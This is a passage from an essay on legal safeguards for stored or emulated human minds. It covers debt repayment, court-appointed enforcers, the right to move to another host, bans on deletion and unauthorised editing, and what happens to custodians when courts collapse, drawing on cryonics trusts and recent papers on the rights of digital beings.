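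The engineer should repay the debt with a share of what she earns above her running costs. If she earned $50,000 a year above those costs and paid a quarter of it, a debt of $167,000 would take her about thirteen years to repay without interest. That is longer than the ten years of service the archive first asked for, but during that time she could build bridges for whoever she liked and choose the machine she ran on.

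The cap might leave some people in storage who would have accepted harsh terms. The earlier example valued storage at 0, a harsh revival at 10 and a decent one at 50. With those values, if every custodian would otherwise offer harsh terms, the cap raises the average outcome as long as more than one in five still revives people, but anyone whose custodian gives up is worse off than she would have been without it.

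Lawmakers can reduce this problem in two ways. They can follow the salvage courts, which let the rescue happen and correct the price later. Judges would have to be fairly generous, because custodians who expected to lose money would stop attempting revivals. Lawmakers can also require any custodian who won't revive a stored person at the capped price to hand her file to someone who will. A custodian then couldn't use the law as an excuse for keeping her in storage. She would stay there only if nobody would revive her at a price that covered the cost.

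### Who could sue for her

All these rules need somebody who can enforce them while the stored person isn't running. Alcor's lawyers ran into this problem when they designed the Patient Care Trust. The trust was meant to benefit the patients, but they were legally dead and couldn't be its beneficiaries. Alcor became the beneficiary instead, and it can act if the trustees neglect their duties. Disputes between Alcor and the trustees go to binding arbitration. If Alcor and the trustees were both content to wait forever, the patients would have no say.

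*The Venturist Cryonics Trust Agreement* counts preserved members among the trustors, the people who create or fund a trust. But the society's directors, who are also the trustees, represent the trustors and can amend the trust by a two-thirds vote, in which the preserved members themselves have no say.

Charities usually answer to a public official as well. A petition on the California Attorney General's website, which followed an audit, names the trustees of the Eva Lindskog Trust as respondents. One of them, appointed after the audit began, allegedly still knew nothing about a charitable trustee's duties in September 2013. A public official can catch trustees whom nobody else is watching, but an official who supervises thousands of charities might not notice that one engineer is missing.

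The law on pets is a better model. Many American states let people leave money in trust for an animal, which can't sue either. The owner can name someone to enforce the trust, and if there isn't one, a court can appoint someone. Anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare can ask the court to do so.

A stored mind could have an enforcer with a right to see the archive's logs and a budget that the archive can't cut. This person shouldn't be an heir who would lose money if she were revived. The law would also need to pause the time limits on her legal claims while she is stored. Many claims expire after a few years, so an archive could otherwise edit her, wait, and revive her when it was too late to sue.

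### Moving to another host

The enforcer could demand a stored person's transfer to a safer archive, and once she is awake, she should be able to demand it herself. McKenzie and colleagues mention the worry that a person's emulation might run on an operating system controlled by someone who doesn't have that person's interests at heart. The freedom to leave is the most direct protection against this.

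Current contracts offer much less protection. If Alcor can no longer maintain its patients, it must try to find another organisation to do so, and must give the contacts a member has named ninety days' notice before it stops preserving that member. But it does not have to hand over the remains to anyone who claims them.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives living people a right to transfer some of their data to another service, but it doesn't cover the dead. A stored person would also need more than her data, because a file that runs only on the archive's secret software would be useless elsewhere. A right to transfer should therefore include whatever the new host needs to run her, and the old host should have to delete its copies. Because nobody could be sure that it had, the law should make running a retained copy a serious crime.

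*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further for AI systems, proposing that they should own both their parameters and the computing power they need to exist, and that they should be unable to give up this ownership. If the engineer had that right, she couldn't pledge her own hardware to a lender, so no lender could repossess it. But the right wouldn't by itself provide the hardware, and lenders would charge more, or refuse to lend, if they couldn't take back what they had paid for. Someone would still have to decide what happens to an upload who can't afford to run. At a minimum, her host should save her current state and offer it to other hosts before switching her off.

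### Protection from deletion and editing

The same proposal would make deletion a crime. That would stop a custodian from threatening to delete the engineer, but not from keeping her inactive in storage forever. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI systems that count as persons should have a right to continued existence, including protection from permanent deletion and a right to a single identity free from tampering, but that switching such a system off while preserving its state would restrict only its liberty. Governments already restrict people's liberty through quarantine or prison, subject to due process.

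This distinction makes sense for a government that needs to stop a dangerous AI system, but it would be dangerous for an archive to rely on it. An archive that paused the engineer over an unpaid bill would be imprisoning her without a hearing. A pause also harms her more the longer it lasts, and one that never ended would leave her no better off than deletion. Any permission to pause her should therefore expire unless a court renews it.

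*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that people should start designing institutions for the rights of digital beings before rapid progress in AI makes the decisions urgent. It discusses letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue over injuries, and it considers a ban on simulating living people without their consent. The right to sue would be especially valuable to the engineer once she was awake. The right to make contracts would help her too, but it would need the limits on debt and control because she could otherwise sign a terrible one. A ban that covered only living people would stop protecting her when she died, just as the archive gained control of her, so it would have to cover stored minds as well.

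Existing rights to correct personal data are a poor substitute for a ban on editing. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026), which concerns AI systems that model how a particular person thinks, notes that correction is difficult when the data is a model's internal state instead of an entry in a form. In its example, Diego agrees to let a clinic use his data without realising that the clinic will simulate his likely reactions. Its proposed remedy includes a right to know when one is being simulated. For the engineer, that could mean a right to learn how many trial runs the archive had made.

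A ban on unauthorised editing of a stored mind should apply whether or not the person complains, since the edit itself might have made them grateful for it. The archive should have to prove that the person authorised each change. If it can't produce the original file, it should not be able to enforce any contract the person signed after the edit. Restoring someone from an older checkpoint without their permission should also count as an edit.

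Permission given once may not settle what happens later. In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined the public documents of 93 services, most of which create memorials or AI versions of dead people or pets. They found that 82 services gave little information about consent or authority, 82 gave little about how to object or seek a remedy, and 77 gave little about deletion or export. These services don't hold stored minds. One researcher did most of the coding, and it relied on public pages, so some services may have better controls that they don't advertise.

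The changes in control that Shi and DiFranzo describe would still matter for stored minds. A man might help build a chatbot of himself before he dies without settling who inherits control of it, or whether the company may later replace the model behind it. Shi and DiFranzo want permission to remain traceable as the recreation passes between people and companies. They would let affected relatives ask for notice, review or correction without giving everyone an equal veto. This would suit the engineer's daughter, who could challenge an edit that made her mother more obedient but couldn't order one to make her mother easier to get along with.

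### When there are no courts

A catastrophe that left one archive with the only copy of the engineer might also destroy the courts that could restrain that archive. Legal safeguards such as Alcor's trust depend on courts. The trust binds any successor organisation that holds the patients, but if Alcor disappears before the trust has become a separate legal entity, the trustees must ask a court to make it one, or the trust ends. They might be able to do this if Alcor went bankrupt, but they are unlikely to find a working court after a war.

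Some safeguards would still work if the courts collapsed. Archives in different countries are less likely to fall at the same time, and people who hold separate parts of a key can refuse to combine them without a court order. The custodian may also expect the courts to return. Suppose he could gain $500,000 from the engineer's labour and thinks there is a 30% chance that a future court will punish him. The punishment would have to cost him more than about $1.7 million for his expected loss to exceed his gain.

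A custodian has some historical reason to gamble on escaping full punishment. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted the industrialist Alfried Krupp of crimes that included using forced labour, sentenced him to twelve years in prison and took his property. The American authorities released him in 1951 and gave the property back. A law passed before the catastrophe, with no time limit on prosecutions, would at least make it harder for a custodian to claim later that nobody had known the rules.

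Even an honest custodian with 10,000 stored minds and enough power to run a hundred would have to choose whom to revive. He could obey every rule against demanding labour and still put the most compliant people first. Depositors could remove that choice by agreeing on an order in advance, perhaps by lottery, although the survivors might reasonably want to revive doctors first.
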